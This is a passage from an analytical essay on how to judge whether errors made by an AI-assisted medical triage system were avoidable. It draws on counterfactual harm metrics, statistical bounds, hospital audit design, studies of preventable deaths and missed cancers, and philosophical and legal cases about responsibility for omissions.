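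Richens and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, but the first kills nobody. Half of the people killed by the second would have recovered without it. They make up 10% of all patients, so the treatment's harm is 0.1. Doctors prefer the first treatment, and they might likewise prefer an AI system that makes only errors they would have made themselves.

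Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, reverse the comparison. They start with what an expert actually decided on her own and ask what she would have decided with the system:

harm = expected value of max(0, R(alone) − R(with the system))

R is 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong, and the expectation is over what she might have decided with the system. Harm is possible only in cases that she got right alone. They favour this version because a hospital can ask the question before using the system on any patient. The systems they study make the expert choose from a short list of answers. This helps her on average, but the list sometimes leaves out the correct answer that she would have picked without it. In data from two experiments, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

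### Two meanings of complementarity

Preventing harm isn't enough to make an AI useful, since an AI that never influenced a decision would do no harm. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore set two requirements. In their design, an expert first lists the answers she considers plausible, and the AI then removes some and adds others to produce a final list:

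Low counterfactual harm: P(truth not on final list | truth on expert's list) < ε

Complementarity: P(truth on final list | truth not on expert's list) ≥ 1 − δ

The user picks the small numbers ε and δ. If we treat a single diagnosis as a list of one, we can apply both measures to the invented hospital. The doctor alone would have been right about 900 patients, and the system got 20 (2.2%) of these wrong. She would have been wrong about 100, and the system got 45 (45%) of these right.

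The other 55 are exactly the errors that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin call inevitable. Noorani and colleagues treat such errors as the AI's failure to make up for the doctor's weaknesses. Their description seems better for at least 30 of the 55, because in those the network had the right answer and the doctor overruled it.

In a conversation, the same error can fall under either measure, depending on when the person is counted as having had the right answer. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), the person and the AI exchange lists over several rounds. She could be counted as having had the answer if she named it in the current round, in each of the last two, or at any point. The researchers see no single correct choice and let the user decide. Suppose a doctor rightly suspects pneumonia at first but drops the idea after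 talking to the AI. The AI led her away from the truth if her first thought counts, but failed to bring her back if only her latest one does.

Ferrario and colleagues use "complementarity" for something else. For them, a team achieves complementarity on a set of cases if

L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI))

where L is the average loss on those cases. This is what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. In the invented hospital, the team's error rate is 0.075 and the smaller of the other two is 0.060, so the team fails the test. With fewer flags its error rate would be 0.056, and it would pass.

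Complementarity in this sense describes a whole set of cases, so it can't show whether Carla's error was avoidable. Like the human-only baseline, it can also be met by a system that is too unreliable to use. Ferrario and colleagues note that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can achieve complementarity just by performing less badly together than either does alone.

### Irreducible error

The word "inevitable" suggests that nobody could have done better. Statisticians call this irreducible error, which is what remains when someone uses the available information as well as possible.

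Suppose 100 X-rays look identical in every respect, and 30 of them come from patients with pneumonia. Anyone with only the images has to treat them all alike or guess. The best policy is to call them all normal, which produces 30 errors. A blood test might tell the patients apart, so the errors are irreducible only relative to the images. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, make this dependence on information explicit. Their measure of the best achievable result can be written as

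lowest loss with information I = minimum over decision rules d of E[loss(truth, d(I))]

The available information, I, can be what the doctor knows, what the AI supplies, or both. Having both can never raise the lowest achievable loss, because a perfect decision-maker could ignore whatever didn't help. Real doctors can do worse with both, for example by treating the AI's answer as new evidence when it is based on the same shadow they have already seen.

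Anna's error shows that an inevitable error need not be irreducible. An avoidable error can belong to the irreducible part. If the AI calls one of the 30 sick patients normal, and the doctor would have guessed "pneumonia" that day, the error is avoidable under the definition. But she would have been right only by luck, and a hospital that relied on such guesses would make more errors overall.

### Whether to keep the human-only baseline

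The best argument for the human-only baseline is that it describes what the AI replaced. Carla used to have a doctor who would have found her pneumonia, and she can reasonably complain about losing that doctor even if the new system helps other patients more.

A baseline fixed in advance also protects against hindsight. For almost any error, someone can find thresholds that would have prevented it. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.5 would have sent Carla to the doctor and left Anna to the network, but we can pick them only because we know both outcomes. They might do worse on the next thousand patients.

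But judging a system against a baseline that is easy to beat excuses too much. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, imagines someone facing a panel of buttons numbered 0 to 99. If he presses none, a victim suffers pain at level 100. If he presses one, she suffers at the level of its number. He presses 99. This benefits her slightly compared with doing nothing, but he could have pressed 0 just as easily. Similarly, a hospital's doctors might misread 40% of X-rays and its new system 39%. The system would be blameless by the human-only baseline, even if a simple threshold change would cut its errors to 5%.

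This problem is likely to get worse. Amin and colleagues' model predicts that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually outperform a person with AI. Showing that a person with AI does better than an unaided person will then mean very little, because the AI alone would do better still.

Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends a fixed standard for harm against Norcross, who thinks the right comparison depends on the context. According to Norcross, Eggleston accepts that pressing button 99 benefits the victim but denies that this excuses it, because there were still strong moral reasons to press another button. This is a fair reply about harm, but it doesn't defend a measure of blameworthiness, which should capture how far the agent is to blame.

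Norcross also shows that a fixed baseline can be ambiguous. Eggleston considers two versions, one in which the agent does nothing and one in which he isn't there. Suppose a bystander would have pressed 0 if the agent hadn't been there. Then pressing 99 benefits the victim by the first version and harms her by the second. "Without the AI" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the same doctor reads 1,000 images in the time she now spends on 200, or that the hospital hires more doctors. In the first case, a tired doctor might have missed Carla's shadow, which would make the error inevitable.

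The main alternative is to compare the system with the best feasible option. This is closer to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original definition, which Qi, Schölkopf and Jin adapted. That definition compares an action with every alternative open to the agent, multiplies each difference in probability by the discount (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost, and takes the largest result.

Suppose the cost is the number of X-rays that doctors read, and N is 1,250. Adding a second doctor would prevent a net 20 errors per 1,000 patients but require 200 more readings, which gives 0.020 × 0.84 = 0.0168. The best expert would prevent 50 but require 800 more readings, which gives 0.018. Flagging fewer images would prevent 19 and save work, so there is no discount and the result is 0.019, the largest of the three. The system is therefore blameworthy mainly because of badly set thresholds. With an N of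 5,000, cost matters less and the expert gives the largest result, 0.042, so the hospital would be blameworthy for not hiring her.

Someone therefore has to decide how great the burden of avoiding an error must be to excuse it, and also what counted as feasible. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, when its driver, Bob, would need 10 to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Bob insists that he would have found a way to avoid injury if the car had alerted him, but he would not have had time to take over. The engineers who designed the car might still have been able to provide an earlier alert, if better sensors could have detected the stationary car from further away.

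Beckers and colleagues also discuss a hospital whose AI reads brain scans more accurately than people do. The AI misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have caught it, but the hospital argues that using the AI was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default and don't try to settle it.

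Both sides may be right. The patient was worse off than he would have been with a human reader, so the error was avoidable in Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's sense, and the family may have a claim to compensation. But that doesn't mean anyone deserves blame if the hospital had no better policy available. The human-only baseline is suited to judging whether the AI left a particular patient worse off. The best feasible alternative is a better baseline for judging blame, provided that people could have identified it beforehand and that they judge it by its results across all patients.

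The feasible alternatives also depend on who is choosing. In Anna's case, the designers could have flagged fewer images, and the hospital could have paid for a second reading. The doctor could only have read the X-ray more carefully or given the network's answer more weight.

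## Whether anyone can know that an error was avoidable

The network gave Carla's X-ray a score of 0.06, so no doctor looked at it. Calling that error avoidable means claiming that a doctor would have found the pneumonia. In an invented example, the author can decide that the doctor would have, but a real hospital has no doctor's answer for an unflagged case. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin avoided this problem in their pneumonia study by using a neural network in place of the doctor.

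### What error rates can settle

Suppose a hospital knows only that the joint system errs in 15% of cases and that its doctors, working alone, erred in 10%. The doctor would also have made every inevitable error, so inevitable errors can't exceed 10% of cases. If the system repeats all the doctor's errors, 10% of cases are inevitable errors and the other 5% are avoidable. If it repeats none of them, all 15% are avoidable. Avoidable errors therefore make up between 5% and 15% of cases, which is between a third and all of the system's errors. In general, with J for the joint system's error rate and H for the human's,

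max(0, J − H) ≤ avoidable errors ≤ min(J, 1 − H)

The upper limit includes 1 − H because an error is avoidable only if the doctor would have been right.

The lower limit is the degree of blameworthiness as Qi, Schölkopf and Jin define it, before any discount for cost. A hospital can therefore work out how blameworthy its system is without knowing how many errors were avoidable, let alone which ones.

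More detailed error rates can narrow the range. If the doctor decides flagged cases just as she would alone, all errors on those cases are inevitable. If those errors make up 4 percentage points of the 15% error rate, avoidable errors can't exceed 11%. Splitting the patients into groups can also raise the minimum. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients the system misdiagnoses 110 children and 40 adults, where the doctor alone would have misdiagnosed 30 children and 70 adults. The totals are still 150 and 100, but the minimum rises from 50 to 80 because at least 80 of the errors on children must be avoidable.

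The two rates also have to describe similar patients, and they may not if the doctors' 10% was measured before the AI arrived. A randomised trial solves that problem. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, one group had standard breast screening by two radiologists and the other had screening supported by AI. According to Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026), AI-supported screening detected more cancers, and radiologists did far fewer readings.

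Even this result doesn't show how many errors were avoidable. Suppose each group contained 160 women with cancer, and that standard screening found 100 of the cancers and AI-supported screening found 129. Standard screening then missed 60 cancers and AI-supported screening missed 31. Two radiologists might have found anywhere from none to all of those 31, and nobody can tell how many because nobody screened the same woman both ways. England launched a bigger trial in November 2026 that is set to involve nearly 700,000 women, as CNA reported in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It should measure error rates more precisely, but even knowing both rates perfectly wouldn't narrow the range from none to 31.

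### Assumptions that narrow the range

Straitouri and colleagues faced the same difficulty in estimating how often their short lists of answers do harm, by turning an expert's right answer into a wrong one. They considered two assumptions:

- *Counterfactual monotonicity*: if an expert would pick the right answer from a longer list, she would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it.
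- *Interventional monotonicity*: experts are, on average, at least as likely to pick the right answer from the shorter list.

Nobody can test the first, because it compares what the same person would do on the same occasion with two different lists. Researchers can test the second by giving different lists to different people. Straitouri and colleagues did this using 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People did better with shorter lists, except when the photographs were very easy to sort.

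The untestable assumption gives an exact answer and the testable one only a range:

A ≤ harm ≤ A + B

A = P(right alone, and the right answer is not on the list)

B = P(wrong alone, and the right answer is on the list)

Under counterfactual monotonicity, harm equals A, because a list can cause harm only by leaving out the right answer. Under interventional monotonicity, a list that includes the right answer may still mislead some people. But people can't fail more often with such a list than they would alone, so these cases add at most B to the harm.

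Suppose an expert working alone gets 800 of 1,000 images right. The list leaves out the right answer for 20 of those 800, and includes it for 180 of the 200 she gets wrong. Harm is then exactly 2% under the first assumption and between 2% and 20% under the second. Straitouri and colleagues also often found a large gap between the lower and upper limits in their data. For one classifier, the upper limit stayed at about 23% however they set the length of the lists, and people working without a list got roughly the same share of those photographs wrong.

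The main experiments used 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people and lists from five different classifiers. Every system that shortened the list did some harm. This finding doesn't depend on the untestable assumption, because A is the minimum under either assumption. On the hardest photographs analysed, the most accurate systems harmed people in more than 1% of cases. On easier ones, there was almost no conflict between accuracy and avoiding harm.

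A system that flags cases can be seen as a special case of one that gives the doctor a list of answers. The list contains only the network's answer if the X-ray is unflagged, and every possible answer if it is flagged. If the flag itself doesn't influence the doctor, B disappears, because a single right answer can't mislead her and a full list doesn't change her decision. The avoidable errors are then exactly the unflagged cases that the network gets wrong and the doctor would get right. A hospital could count these errors without assuming either kind of monotonicity if it had its doctors read a batch of X-rays before switching the system on.

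Assumptions are needed again if the doctor sees the network's answer. The table of eight combinations in the previous section relied on the assumption that the doctor never changes her mind when the network agrees with her. This is plausible, but it can't be tested for an individual patient.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Few hospitals have unaided human readings for the cases their AI decides. Palomba and colleagues ask what an evaluator can learn without those readings, and distinguish two scenarios.

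In the first, the evaluator can run the model on flagged cases too, so she can check whether each flag helped. On a set of chest X-rays, passing a fifth of the images to humans raised accuracy on those images by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 26 points for male patients, but for female patients it was smaller and could have been due to chance. On photographs of galaxies, flagging had no clear benefit and sometimes made the answers worse. These figures describe only flagged cases, though, and errors like Carla's happen on unflagged ones.

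In the second scenario, the evaluator has only the model's answers on unflagged cases and the human's on flagged ones. Here Palomba and colleagues use a *regression discontinuity design*, which economists often use to evaluate policies with a cutoff. X-rays that score 0.19 and 0.21 should be about equally difficult, but the network decides one and a doctor the other. If accuracy jumps at 0.2, the change of decision-maker probably explains it.

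Suppose that, of every 100 patients who score close to 0.2, 20 have pneumonia. Just below the threshold, the network calls all 100 normal and gets 80 right. Just above it, the doctor finds 15 of the 20 cases of pneumonia and wrongly diagnoses 4 healthy patients, so she gets 91 right. The estimated effect of flagging is a net gain of 11 percentage points, because flagging would correct 15 errors and introduce 4.

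In this example, the hospital can go one step further than Palomba and colleagues do. Just below 0.2 the network always answers "normal", so it is wrong only when the patient has pneumonia. If sick patients just above and just below the threshold are alike, 15 out of 20 (75%) of the network's errors just below it are avoidable. The hospital still can't tell from this comparison which patients those are. It also can't use the comparison to judge the errors for Ben and Carla, whose images scored 0.06, because no doctor reads images with scores near that.

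The method assumes that neither the human's average accuracy nor the model's would change abruptly at the threshold if each decided the cases on both sides. Palomba and colleagues point out that evaluators can't verify this but can look for signs that it is false. Cases might bunch up on one side of the threshold, patients' ages might jump there, or the method might find an effect at a threshold the flagging rule doesn't use. The method would also mislead if doctors made a special effort on flagged cases, because it would measure how well they read flagged images rather than how well they would read if they had to read every image.

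Palomba and colleagues tried the method with seven deferring systems on five datasets. It worked well on the artificial dataset, which they built so that the human was better at some cases and the model at others. With 80% of cases flagged, the human was 36 points less accurate than the model at the threshold, so the system was flagging too much. With 40% flagged, the human was 49 points more accurate. On the four real datasets, most of the estimates couldn't be distinguished from zero, perhaps because too few cases lay near the threshold. One exception was a hate speech detection system. When it flagged 10% of posts, humans were 35 points more accurate at the threshold.

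### When the doctor is inconsistent

Doctors don't always give the same answer to the same image. Suppose a doctor reads Carla's X-ray ten times over several months, mixed in with others so that she doesn't recognise it, and finds the pneumonia seven times. In a structural causal model, whether she would have found it on the day Carla came in still has a definite answer, because the background variables include whatever would have affected her judgement. But nobody can recover those variables for a reading that never happened, so the most anyone can say is that the error was avoidable with probability 0.7.

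Rounding 0.7 up and calling the error avoidable leads to a wrong count of avoidable errors. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) explain why in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, which criticises a British government plan to count a hospital death as avoidable if a reviewer put the chance of preventing it above 50%. If 100 deaths each had a 60% chance of being preventable, better care would have prevented about 60, but the plan would count 100. If each had a 20% chance, better care would have prevented about 20, but the plan would count none. They recommend keeping the probabilities and averaging them. For missed pneumonia, that means adding up the probabilities that a doctor would have found each case.

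The same average can arise in different ways that call for different remedies. Suppose a doctor rereads 100 X-rays on which the network missed pneumonia, and finds it in 70. Perhaps 70 of the images are easy for her and 30 impossible, or perhaps she has a 70% chance with each one. If she read them all a second time, she would find the pneumonia both times in about 70 images in the first case, but only about 49 in the second. Having her read every image twice would gain nothing if 30 are impossible, but two independent readings would catch about 91 if she has a 70% chance with each.

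Inconsistency also complicates flagged cases. The doctor took Anna's pneumonia for an old scar, but she might have got it right on seven days out of ten. If the human-only baseline is a fresh reading on another day, Anna's error was probably avoidable, and under the rule the AI and the designers would be held responsible for a case that the system had correctly passed to her. The doctor would escape responsibility for a lapse because she is usually right. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin can avoid this by keeping the background variables the same in both systems, so that the doctor has the same lapse in the baseline and Anna's error stays inevitable.

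### How well experts judge avoidability afterwards

One way to judge whether an error was avoidable is to ask experts, as medicine has long done with hospital deaths. For Hayward and Hofer's *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), doctors reviewed the records of 111 patients who died in seven US veterans' hospitals. The doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but rated only 6% "probably or definitely preventable", according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*.

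Hayward and Hofer's subtitle was "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer", and later work supports it. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) analysed 383 reviews of 111 American deaths and 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the deaths. For a single review, it was 0.27 in the British data and 0.23 in the American. The rest of the variation came from differences between reviewers and from inconsistency. A hospital would need to average about 12 independent reviews to judge one death with a reliability of 0.8.

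Unreliable reviews also inflate the number of deaths that look preventable, because an unusually harsh rating counts even if no other reviewer would agree. In about 9% of the British ratings, the reviewer judged the death "probably" or "definitely" preventable. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues adjusted for inconsistency, fewer than 1% of deaths fell into those categories.

Even so, better care might have saved more than a few of these patients. On average, the British reviewers put the chance of prevention at 17.5%. If the ratings are taken at face value and added up as Abel and Lyratzopoulos suggest, about 33 of the 191 deaths were preventable. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that the ratings can be read this way. They think reviewers can roughly rank deaths by preventability, but see no evidence that a rating of 20% means one death in five could have been prevented. They would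 rather ask reviewers how good the care was.

Other studies have found similar disagreement. In *Trauma-related preventable death*, a panel of five specialists sorted 36 deaths at an Amsterdam hospital into preventable, potentially preventable and non-preventable. Their agreement was 0.298, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Estimates of what share of hospital deaths are preventable range from 6% to 27%, as Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) note in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*. A later pooling of eight studies, summarised by the US government's patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, gives 3.1%.

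It is harder to know whether optimal care would have saved a patient than whether a doctor would have spotted a shadow on an X-ray, because a hospital can show the same X-ray to another doctor but cannot treat a dead patient again.

### Cancers missed at screening

Breast screening programmes have for years reviewed *interval cancers*, which appear after a woman's screening mammogram was read as normal and before her next screening. Radiologists go back to the earlier mammogram and decide whether the cancer was visible. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* uses three categories. "True negative" means the cancer was not visible at all, and "false negative" means the radiologist missed or misinterpreted it. The middle category, "minimal signs", covers signs that reviewers can see in retrospect but that are too subtle to count as missed.

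Errors in the middle category are hard to sort into inevitable and avoidable. The category reflects a judgement about what a radiologist can reasonably be expected to notice, but whether an error was avoidable depends on whether she would actually have noticed the signs, and some radiologists do act on subtle ones.

The sorting is also vulnerable to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee once you know what it was. A reviewer who knows that a woman has cancer, and where, will look harder at that spot. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study that compared reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers with others who came across the same mammograms during routine work. The informed reviewers more often said the cancer had been visible. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite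 evidence that doctors who review records also judge care more harshly when the patient did badly.

Researchers have tried several ways to limit this. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at the screening mammogram before they saw the one that led to the diagnosis. The radiologists in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, by contrast, had the location of the cancer and the later images available throughout. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, researchers mixed 90 normal mammograms in with the interval cancers and didn't tell three radiologists which were which. This is better than an informed review, but the radiologists would still see far more cancers than in ordinary screening, which might make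 them more suspicious.

The way reviewers combine their opinions also affects whether an error appears avoidable. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* reports on 110 mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as normal, from women who later turned out to have cancer. Five radiologists first read them blind. In 53 cases none of the five saw anything suspicious, and the researchers classed those as true negatives. In the other 57, at least one did, and the group then discussed those cases with the later images available. Although 57 is about half of the cases, a single radiologist could have caught far fewer of these cancers. If each of the five had independently marked just 14% of the mammograms, about 53% would have been marked by at least one of them.

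A cancer that no radiologist could see on the mammogram may still be detectable by another method. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI picked out women at high risk whose mammograms had been read as negative. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. Some of the failures that the scans prevented may have been inevitable for a radiologist with only the mammogram.

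### What an organisation would have to record

To estimate how many of its system's errors are avoidable, a hospital would need to keep:

- the network's output for every case, the thresholds in force and whether the system flagged it
- what the reviewer saw on flagged cases, and her own answer before she saw the network's
- blind human readings of a random sample of unflagged cases
- the eventual diagnosis, including for patients whom the system sent home

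Most systems could log the first two automatically. The blind readings take doctors' time, and the sample has to be fairly large because avoidable errors are rare. The invented hospital from the previous section had 15 among 800 unflagged cases. If a larger hospital's AI decided 80,000 cases a year and made avoidable errors at the same rate, it would make 1,500 of them. A random sample of 800 cases would contain about 15, but by chance it could easily contain 8 or 23, so the hospital's estimate for the year could be anywhere from 800 to 2,300.

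The hospital can estimate the number of avoidable errors more precisely with the same effort by sampling more heavily where it expects errors. Doctors might read one in 20 of the unflagged images that score close to a threshold and one in 200 of the rest. Each avoidable error they find would then count as 20 or 200. One blind reading per image is enough to estimate the total, because a doctor's good and bad days average out. A smaller set of images should get two or more readings, to show how consistent the doctors are.

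Palomba and colleagues consider it impractical, and possibly unethical, to decide at random which cases go to a human. This is a strong objection to withholding a doctor from patients who need one, but a much weaker objection to an audit that only adds doctors' readings. If the doctor finds pneumonia that the network missed, the hospital can call the patient back.

The readings should resemble the human-only baseline as closely as possible. The doctors should come from the same group that reviews flagged cases, and they should not see the network's answer or know the outcome. If the hospital mixes audit images into the queue of flagged ones, the doctors will assume that the AI was unsure about them, which may change how they read. A separate session of ordinary X-rays, read without any AI, would be closer to the baseline.

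The eventual diagnosis is the hardest of the four to get. A hospital usually learns that the system wrongly sent a patient home only if she comes back ill, but she may go elsewhere or recover without treatment. The hospital could follow up everyone in the random sample, or offer some of them a more accurate test.

An audit of this kind probably won't include Carla's X-ray. If she complains, the hospital can still mix it in with ordinary images and have a dozen doctors read it blind. If nine of them find the pneumonia, the probability that the error was avoidable is roughly 0.75, assuming that one of those doctors, chosen at random, would have read her X-ray on the day.

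## Failing to flag when flagging would not have helped

Suppose the hospital runs the same test on Ben's X-ray, and none of the dozen doctors finds the pneumonia. The network gave his image a score of 0.06 and the system sent him home. If the system had flagged the image, a doctor would have sent him home too. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rule still makes the AI and the designers responsible for the error. Many people would object that nobody can be responsible for skipping a step that would have achieved nothing.

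### An argument that nobody is responsible

Set out in full, the objection is:

1. A party is responsible for an outcome only if something it did or failed to do caused the outcome.
2. Failing to do something causes an outcome only if doing it would have prevented the outcome.
3. Flagging Ben's X-ray would not have prevented the error.
4. Nothing else that the AI, the designers or the doctor did or failed to do caused the error.
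5. So nobody is responsible for the error.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to challenge. Philosophers have focused mostly on cases relevant to the second premise.

### Hidden sharks

John is walking along a beach when he sees a child drowning. He believes he could easily save the child, but he is too lazy to try, and the child drowns. John doesn't know that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he could reach the child. In this case, called Sharks, John seems blameworthy for not trying but not for failing to save the child. Premise 2 explains why, since jumping in would not have saved the child.

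A case modelled on one the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969 suggests the opposite. Black wants Jones to vote for candidate A, and has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones starts to favour anyone else, Black will use the chip to make him vote for A. But Jones votes for A on his own, and Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible for his vote even though he couldn't have voted differently. If that doesn't excuse Jones, it is unclear why the sharks should excuse John.

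Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, links the two cases through three others:

- *Penned-in Sharks*: The sharks are in a pen, but an evil observer would have released them if John had jumped in.
- *Sloth*: There are no sharks. If John had seriously considered a rescue, the observer would have given him an irresistible urge not to attempt it.
- *Hero*: John saves the child. If he had seriously considered walking on, a kind observer would have given him an irresistible urge to save the child.

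Hero has the same structure as the voting case. Anyone who excuses John in Sharks but holds Jones responsible has to find a relevant difference between their cases.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think John is responsible in Penned-in Sharks but not in Sharks. When we ask what would have happened if John had jumped in, they think we should assume that no new event sets off a separate chain leading to the child's death. In Penned-in Sharks, the observer's release of the sharks would be such an event, so they ignore it. They don't ignore the attack in Sharks, where the sharks are already free, because John's own jump would have led to it. Swenson objects that John's jump would also have led the observer to release the sharks.

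Randolph Clarke distinguishes Penned-in Sharks from Sloth. He thinks someone is responsible for not doing something only if he would have been able to do it had he intended to. In both shark cases John could have intended a rescue and still failed. In Sloth the observer would have stopped him from forming the intention, so Clarke's condition doesn't excuse him. Swenson replies with a version of the voting case in which Black acts only after Jones has formed the intention to vote for someone else. Jones again votes for A unprompted. Clarke's condition implies that Jones isn't responsible for not voting for B, yet he seems responsible for voting for A, and he knows that voting for A means not voting for B. Clarke answers that an omission is the absence of an action, so the requirements for responsibility may differ from those for actions, but Swenson doesn't see why that should matter.

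Carolina Sartorio has defended premise 2. Swenson tests it with Frankfurt's case of Stanley, who deliberately sits still for five minutes, alone in a room. Somebody would have stopped him from moving if he had tried. Stanley seems to have caused the lack of movement in the room, although the room would have been just as still if he had tried to move. Swenson thinks people who hold Jones responsible should therefore reject premise 2.

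Swenson is more inclined to doubt that Jones is responsible. He finds the verdict on Sharks more convincing and its story more realistic, and he has trouble saying what Jones should have done instead. He accepts that someone could reason the other way and conclude that John is responsible even in Sharks.

Ben's case is most like Sharks. The doctor already couldn't see the shadow, just as the sharks were already in the water, so the flag would have been useless without anyone intervening. Fischer and Ravizza, Clarke, Sartorio and Swenson all excuse John in Sharks. So even if premise 2 has exceptions, Ben's case probably isn't one of them.

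### Two workers and two buttons

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, argues against premise 1. She imagines a leak at a chemical plant that will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other. Each decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

Neither worker could have prevented the explosion alone, because the other did not press their button. If premises 1 and 2 are both true, neither worker would be responsible, since the other's wrongdoing would excuse each of them. Sartorio finds this unacceptable because the explosion happened only because both behaved badly.

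To show that neither worker caused the explosion, she replaces the second worker with a machine that is supposed to press the second button but jams. She argues that the first worker's failure didn't cause the explosion in this version, because otherwise a surgeon who didn't operate on an inoperable tumour would have caused the patient's death. Whether a person or a machine failed to press the second button can't affect what the first worker caused. So he didn't cause the explosion in the original story either, although he is responsible for it there.

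According to Sartorio, the workers' joint failure to press both buttons caused the outcome, and each worker is responsible for that failure. She therefore replaces premise 1 with the weaker principle that someone is responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it.

One reply is that this doesn't explain the difference between the two stories. In the version where the machine jammed, the failure to press both buttons also caused the explosion, and the first worker was also reading his magazine. Sartorio says he isn't responsible for the joint failure in that version, but she leaves it to a future account of moral luck to explain why. Someone who sees no moral difference between a lazy colleague and a jammed machine could hold him responsible for both explosions or for neither.

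One could also keep premise 1 and give up premise 2. On some theories, a cause is whatever was enough, in the circumstances, to produce the effect. Each worker's failure was enough, so each caused the explosion. Sartorio thinks this view would turn almost every omission into a cause of almost everything that follows it.

Her argument doesn't show that anyone is responsible for Ben's error, because a doctor who can't see a faint shadow is like the jammed machine. Her argument seems more relevant if the doctor would have missed the shadow through carelessness. But the second worker did neglect his button, whereas a careless doctor who never received Ben's X-ray hasn't neglected it.

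### If the doctor would have been careless

German and English lawyers have considered cases like this, and some of them reject premise 3 when the only obstacle is someone else's expected misconduct.

In Puppe (1980), *The Result and its Causal Explanation in Criminal Law*, a child is drowning and the mother, who can't swim, fails to alert the lifeguard. The lifeguard, who is the child's estranged father, would have let the child drown, perhaps to avoid paying child support. The mother could say that alerting him would have been useless, and he could say that he didn't know about the danger. Puppe solves this by presuming that the lifeguard would have done what the law required, so the mother's silence counts as a cause of the death.

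England's Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group (a partnership)* (ICLR, 2011). A general practitioner negligently delayed sending a child to hospital, the hospital then treated her inadequately, and she was left with permanent damage to her hip. The trial judge decided that the doctor's delay didn't cause the damage, but the appeal judges disagreed by two to one (Solicitors Journal, *clinical negligence*). Lord Neuberger held that a doctor who fails to refer a patient can't escape liability by showing that the hospital would have been negligent anyway.

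The presumption doesn't help a patient who would have ended up in the same position with proper care. In *Bolitho*, a doctor failed to attend a child who was struggling to breathe. She later said she wouldn't have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. According to Lord Justice Hobhouse in *Joyce v Merton, Sutton and Wandsworth Health Authority*, the child's lawyers had to prove that continued proper care would have led to the tube being inserted. They lost because the courts accepted that a competent doctor might have decided against inserting it.

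Applied to flagging, this approach would replace the human-only baseline with one in which the reviewer takes proper care. If Ben's doctor would have missed the shadow because she signs reports without opening the images, the error in his case would count as avoidable. Under Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's definition, it counts as inevitable whatever her reason for missing the shadow.

### The network's wrong answer

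Premise 4 overlooks the most obvious cause of Ben's error, which is that the network called his X-ray normal. In the equations from the first section,

Y = (1 − G) × M + G × H

For Ben, G, M and H are all 0, so the final decision Y is 0, or "normal". Changing G to 1 flags the image but leaves Y at 0, because the doctor gives the same answer, so the failure to flag did not cause the error. Changing M to 1 means the network answers "pneumonia", which changes Y to 1, and Ben would have received treatment. The network's wrong answer therefore caused the error.

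The network's answer is still a cause of the mistake, even if the realistic alternative was for the network to give no answer and the doctor to make the mistake instead. Sartorio (2003), in *The Causal and the Moral*, discusses an assassin who shoots a victim while a backup stands ready to fire if he doesn't. The assassin clearly causes the death, even though the backup would otherwise have fired.

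The flagging rule is more like another of her examples, in which a runaway train is heading for a man stuck on the track. Somebody flips a switch that sends it onto a side track, but the tracks rejoin before they reach him, and the train kills him. Flipping the switch affected only the route. Sartorio explains that if something causes an effect, its absence wouldn't have caused the same effect. Flipping the switch and leaving it alone contribute equally to the death, so neither counts as a cause of it. In the same way, the lower threshold affected only whether the network or the doctor would make the mistake about Ben.

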